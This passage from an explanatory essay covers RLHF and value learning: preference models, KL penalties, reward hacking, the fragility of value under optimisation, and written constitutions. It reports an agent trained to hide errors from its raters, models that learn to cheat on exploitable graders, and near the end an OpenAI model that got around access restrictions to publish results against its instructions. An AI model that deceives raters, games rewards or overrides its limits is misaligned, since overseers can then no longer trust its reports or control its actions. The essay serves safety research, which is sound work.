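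The published argument lists requirements for contextualisation but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. LawZero hopes that a demonstration will persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training at that scale, so the most expensive test would still remain to be done after a small model succeeded.

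## What does the idealisation show about language models trained on human feedback?

Companies have mostly trained their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a simpler method than assistance games, debate or Scientist AI. A language model first learns to imitate human writing by predicting a huge amount of text. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. RLHF is a form of value learning because its later stages infer what people want and train the model to pursue it.

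To turn comparisons into scores, designers need a rule for how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $G(s)$ is the return of an outcome $s$, meaning its total value to the rater, she prefers $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(s) - G(s'))}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that measures how reliably she picks the better outcome. Suppose Ruth compares two plans for her morning, which are worth 3 and 1 to her, and $\beta$ is 1. She picks the better plan with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 88 per cent. Training uses the formula in reverse, so if she picks the first plan 88 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score it 2 points higher.

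The formula assumes the noisily rational planner. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive is one of RLHF's normative assumptions, because it rules out an anti-rational Ruth. The formula has no term for mistakes she makes consistently. If she picks the more flattering of two answers 88 per cent of the time, the reward model will treat the flattery as worth 2 points to her, even if she would be embarrassed to learn that it had swayed her.

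In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that people are noisily rational. They accept that this is not true, but call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive from it. They start from an earlier theorem that if the assumption holds and raters see everything that happens, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible sequence of events up to a constant. This is enough to determine the best policy.

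### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Raters often don't see everything a chatbot does. It may read web pages that its user never opens, or run programs in the background. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can leave error messages in the log or hide them. If the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

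Suppose a successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −2 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed, and that when the log shows no result, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure. She then values such a log at $0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$.

| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as the rater sees it |
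|---|---:|---:|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.2 |

RLHF will therefore teach the agent to hide its errors. For the agent to learn to show them instead, the rater would have to think that more than half of all logs without error messages came from failed runs.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the agent's behaviour more than she would overestimate the best policy, so the agent's behaviour looks better to her. In the opposite problem, which they call overjustification, the agent gives up some real value so that the rater will underestimate its behaviour less. For example, a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. A student anxious to look diligent might spend the whole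 hour on the past week. Similarly, an agent whose rater suspects that silence means idleness may produce long logs that she would rather not read.

Their main theorem is that a policy that is optimal according to the ratings, but not in reality, must show at least one of these two faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that the ratings do not rank as optimal. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Collecting more human comparisons does not help, because the theorem already assumes the learner has infinitely many. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that adjusts the language model without training a separate reward model.

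A rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average, but people rate an agent because they don't know how it behaves. There is some evidence that raters are misled outside toy examples. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites a finding that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing.

Designers could try to correct for what the rater can't see. Suppose they know exactly what she believes when she sees each log. Her ratings then reveal, up to a constant, the average return of the events that might lie behind each log, weighted by her beliefs. Let the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ contain those beliefs, and let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ be the rule that adds up the rewards for individual states into a return. Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity is

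$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The first set contains every change to the returns that averages to zero over the state sequences that could have produced each log. The second contains the returns that rewards for individual states could produce. If the two sets share only zero, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant.

This fails in the first software example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, an average return of 2 could mean that each is worth 2, or that success is worth −8 with errors left visible and 12 with them hidden. An agent that adopted the second interpretation would keep hiding errors even though its designers had modelled the rater correctly. An example about long logs has no such ambiguity, so the correct return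 can be worked out from the ratings.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a corrected version in four small simulations. The ordinary version never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it three times, though they attribute one success to luck. They also prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. For real systems, however, nobody can write down $\mathbf{B}$, because raters differ and a person who reads a log does not form beliefs about the entire state of a computer. It may be more practical to have some raters inspect everything in a small number of cases and to combine their expensive judgements with cheaper ones.

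### Staying close to an imitator

The penalty for moving away from the original model is meant to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an answer from the new model gives, on average, that it came from that model and not the original. If the new model always does something that the original did with probability $q$, but otherwise behaves the same, the divergence is $\ln(1/q)$ nats. A divergence of ten nats corresponds to a $q$ of about 1 in 22,000.

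Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe what the penalised model should converge to. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model plays the part of a prior and the reward that of evidence. Suppose the original model gives a misleading report 1 per cent of the time and an honest one otherwise, and the misleading report earns 5 points more. With $\lambda$ equal to 1, its weight rises from 0.01 to about 1.48, compared with 0.99 for the honest report, so the new model misleads people 60 per cent of the time. If the original model had never given a misleading report, the new one would not either.

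The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on what the original model rules out. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell consider an original model that is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which applies Solomonoff induction to the actions of trusted people. They conclude that the penalty gives little protection in new situations.

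Part of the reason is that KL divergences don't add up as distances do, so a policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the trusted person, while the policy is far from the person. Suppose the person would never phone Ruth's employer, but the imitator can't rule the call out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator is still very close to the person. A new policy that makes the call one time in 1,000 is as close to the imitator as possible, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does something the person never would.

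The main argument is that an open-minded imitator must give some weight to programs that match everything it has seen but act differently later. Suppose it has watched a trusted housekeeper look after Ruth for three years, none of them a leap year. One program predicts the housekeeper's actions perfectly. A second program adds an instruction that, from the first 29 February onwards, it should do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well, so the second has less weight only because it is longer. If the added instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, the second program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.

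The same addition works for every program in the mixture. When 29 February arrives, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to maximising reward from then on, so an agent can do this for a total penalty of about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 30, the penalty is about 21 nats. Cohen and colleagues show that $\Delta$ depends on the length of the description needed for the reward, the new event, the target level of reward and a search for a suitable policy. The bound does not depend on how long the agent then acts or how well the housekeeper behaved.

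More data help only because simple events occur and stop being new. After four years, 29 February is no longer new, but some other event will be. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the elapsed time and the logarithm of that logarithm. A penalty strict enough to prevent near-maximal reward therefore has to stay strict almost regardless of how long the imitator has trained.

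Changing the measure of distance does not solve the problem. With total variation distance, a common alternative, only actions that are optimal for the faulty reward become more likely, even if the imitator is perfect. KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the imitator.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for an effect in a real language model similar to the one in Solomonoff induction. They used Mixtral, an openly available model, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained an agent by reinforcement learning to write the teacher's lines. A second program gave the agent a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

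With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used most of its budget making the first silences likely. Once the conversation had become a series of empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats it could not force complete silence, but it still used most of its budget moving towards silence.

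Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat version 85 per cent of the time, and to the 20-nat version 89 per cent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The agent thus stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but probably moved more than 10 nats away from the people Mixtral imitates.

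With the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20 nats. The average divergence per token was lower in the longer conversations, so a developer who checks only that average could miss a permanent change in behaviour.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into a simple pattern that the imitated people would avoid. It does not show that policies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple, which the theory also needs. The agent was also much too weak for the kind of takeover Cohen and colleagues worry about, and the experiment used only one artificial task with a crude reward.

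They propose replacing the ideal imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose one model of the housekeeper gives probability 0.7 to waking Ruth and 0.3 to leaving her alone, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.6 and 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. If either model gives zero probability to phoning Ruth's employer, the assistant is not allowed to do it.

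If the true model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would. A penalty for diverging from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as a penalty for diverging from the person. The imitator also needs less help over time, since the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and an assistant that avoids everything a person might never do will also miss some good ideas.

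### Later evidence on the penalty

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites later experiments in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviour already present in the original model. In one, an earlier stage of training in which about 1 per cent of the examples showed cheating was enough to prime a model to cheat during reinforcement learning. This fits the claim that an agent can build on possibilities that an imitator gives little weight.

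*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with an exploitable grader. Without a KL penalty, the model cheated in about half of its answers under one of the prompts tested. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing useful change, and the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of its starting value. So the penalty can work against a weak agent, but with the loss of much of the improvement that training was meant to produce.

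*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* notes that the penalty can also fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an alternative that penalises changes in the situations an agent reaches and what it does there, rather than only changes in its choice of actions.

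Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar answers. The system trained with it did better without a KL penalty, whereas the system trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with one. A pessimistic reward model is easier to build than a pessimistic imitator, but it offers no guarantee about actions that a trusted person would never take.

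### What strong optimisation does to a small error

Suppose RLHF produced a reward model that agreed with people almost everywhere. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how close the agreement must be before it is safe to optimise against the reward model without limit. In their model, $f$ assigns each state of the world its value to humans, and $g$ assigns its value to the agent. Developers deploy the agent if $g$ passes some test of similarity to $f$.

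An optimiser turns an initial probability distribution over states into a new one, depending on its power $k$. At zero power nothing changes. As $k$ rises, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where $g$ is as high as it can be. One example gives each state $x$ a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{k\,g(x)}$$

where $p$ is the initial distribution. This has the same form as the policy that RLHF approaches, with $k$ in place of $1/\lambda$, so weakening the penalty corresponds to increasing the optimising power.

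Cross and colleagues call $g$ $\eta$-catastrophic if unlimited optimisation brings the expected human value down to $\eta$ or below for every initial distribution and every optimiser. They call $g$ catastrophic if human value falls to the lowest level that any state has. In one of their examples, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
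|---|---:|---:|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is wrong about one setting in four. If all four are equally likely at first, the expected human value is 0.5. The exponential optimiser lowers this to about 0.26 at a power of 10, where the probability of a crash is 70 per cent, and to less than 0.01 at a power of 50.

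The first theorem covers a world with finitely many states, where people value some states more than others but regard none as perfect. A catastrophic $g$ can pass the test unless the permitted share of errors is below one divided by the number of states, which means that no errors are allowed. For example, twenty on-off switches have about a million settings, so a test that permits one error in a million settings could still pass an agent that prefers the worst setting. The requirement is less strict if people regard several states as perfect, because a catastrophic $g$ must then also be wrong about all of those.

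The second framework has infinitely many states and continuous values. Developers check that $f$ and $g$ rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. Some catastrophic $g$ passes this check, however strict it is. The proof builds such a $g$ by adding to $f$ a very thin spike at the worst state, along with some smaller adjustments. Random checks are unlikely to hit the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

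In the third framework, the agent cares about everything that people care about, and more of each good thing is always better for both. They may still disagree about trade-offs. Suppose a restaurant can divide 10 units of effort between the quality of its meals, $a$, and their number, $b$. The owner values $2a + b$ and the agent values $a + 2b$. The agent puts all 10 units into the number of meals, which is worth 10 to the owner. Putting them all into quality would have been worth 20 to her. A state is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse. By the theorem, an $\eta$-catastrophic agent of this kind exists exactly when some efficient state has a human value of $\eta$ or less.

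These results prove that dangerous value functions exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is not a natural function, and that estimating its probability would require assumptions about what training tends to find. The assumption of unlimited computing power also matters, because a weak optimiser may never reach the spike. They suggest designs that restrict optimisation, such as a quantiliser, which chooses at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of actions instead of always taking the best.

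Tiny errors are harmless in one of Lang and colleagues' theorems because they are tiny in every state. If $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, the state where $g$ is highest is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because $g$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ too high in the first and at most $\varepsilon$ too low in the second. The spike is disastrous here because it is a huge error in a tiny region, which barely affects the average. Average accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence of safety under strong optimisation, whereas a bound on the largest error would be much stronger evidence.

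Experience with language models is consistent with this, though the effect is much less dramatic. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others that trained a language model to score well on a simple reward model, then measured the results with a separate "real" reward function. As the trained model moved away from the original, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along an upside-down parabola.

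### Models that already describe human values well

Present language models can usually identify whether an outcome would be good or bad for someone, and nobody had to solve Christiano's goal inference problem to build them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make researchers more optimistic. He was responding to MIRI, whose members had often said that human values are complex and hard to specify. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish is fulfilled by throwing her out of it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett wrote, would have inferred that he wanted her carried out safely.

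Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. A machine that understands human values may still lie about them or stay silent. Developers have specified human values if they have a function they can use to evaluate any outcome about as well as a person would. A machine cares about human values if it acts on them. Barnett claims that GPT-4 was well on the way to providing a specification, which MIRI had described as a hard problem in its own right. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI ever expected machines to be unable to understand them.

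People constantly write down their normative assumptions, for example when they call something a mistake, an addiction or a bad joke. A model that predicts text learns how people apply these words, and so acquires many of the shared assumptions that, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone can't supply. This is consistent with the theorem, since developers still have to assume that the words mean what people take them to mean. For everyday questions, hardly anyone would dispute that assumption.

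Critics replied that Barnett and MIRI were using "human values" in two senses. The term can mean what people say they value when asked, which a language model can report, or what they would conclude after much more knowledge and reflection, as in the proposals for ideal deliberation. They also argued that the difficult problems begin with machines at or above human ability, so a model like GPT-4 provides little evidence about those problems, and that its sensible answers might still be a poor target for a powerful optimiser.

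Barnett anticipated part of this. He considers it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than people have, and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays, which were about capturing an ordinary person's judgements. He has a good case on that point, but the objection about optimisation is harder to answer. A model may judge a million ordinary outcomes well and still badly overrate a strange one, and a search through enough plans would find it. Barnett's argument therefore makes the specification problem look easier for assistants that do familiar things, but does not give developers a function that is safe to maximise.

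Steiner raises a different doubt in *New year, new research agenda post*. A model that imitates what people write about values might eventually learn the process that produces the writing, which he calls "kind of like learning human values", but it would not separate people's values from the limits of their thinking. If nobody yet knows which experiments would lead to a cure for cancer, a faithful imitation of human judgement may not endorse them, even though people want the cure. It would also accept irreversible changes on weak evidence if people would. Christiano made the same point about perfect prediction, which by itself leads only to imitation.

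Steiner accepts that developers might get good evaluations from a language model by asking clever questions or looking at its internal workings. He also thinks training large models on people's everyday preferences could work, but he worries about unusual cases where it matters what people want to want, as with Sam's cigarettes.

### Written constitutions

Developers also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. Such a document can guide human raters. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, first described in 2022, a language model compares answers using written principles, and its comparisons replace some of the human ratings.

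In terms of the idealised problem, a constitution supplies normative assumptions in ordinary language. For example, it might include an instruction to respect Sam's view that his smoking is an addiction, which no record of his purchases could establish. A constitution also makes the theory of RLHF fit a little better, because Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values and suggest that this is more realistic when raters follow a common document.

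A constitution can rely on the knowledge that Barnett describes, because the model already knows roughly what "honest" or "harmful" means. But it does not show raters anything they could not see before. If the log does not show that an installation failed, a conscientious rater will still give the agent a good rating, even when the constitution requires honesty. The constitution also does not settle what happens when two principles conflict, or guarantee that a model that can explain a principle will follow it.

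### Knowing a rule and following it

An incident at OpenAI illustrates the last of these gaps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes its staff's early use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that improved the results considerably. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

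It had to get around restrictions on outside access to do so. IT Brief New Zealand reports that it found a weakness in about an hour, and that earlier models had failed at this point and given up.

The model had received the rule, so the designers had not forgotten to specify it. The model may have wrongly concluded that the benchmark's instructions took priority, which would be a mistake about what its users wanted. Or it may have been able to tell that they wanted the results kept private, but its training had made it more inclined to finish the task than to respect the limit. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions, which favours the second explanation without proving it, because a block on outside access is further evidence of what the users wanted.

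Developers could give a fresh copy of the model both instructions and ask which one applies. If it reliably answered "Slack only" but still posted to GitHub when doing the work, better knowledge of human values would not fix the problem. In Barnett's terms, the specification would be available but would not control the model's actions. If it gave the wrong answer, clearer instructions or better training data might be enough.

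OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It reports that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, and it restored limited access. It accepts that evaluation conditions never fully match real use, so it combines evaluations with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.
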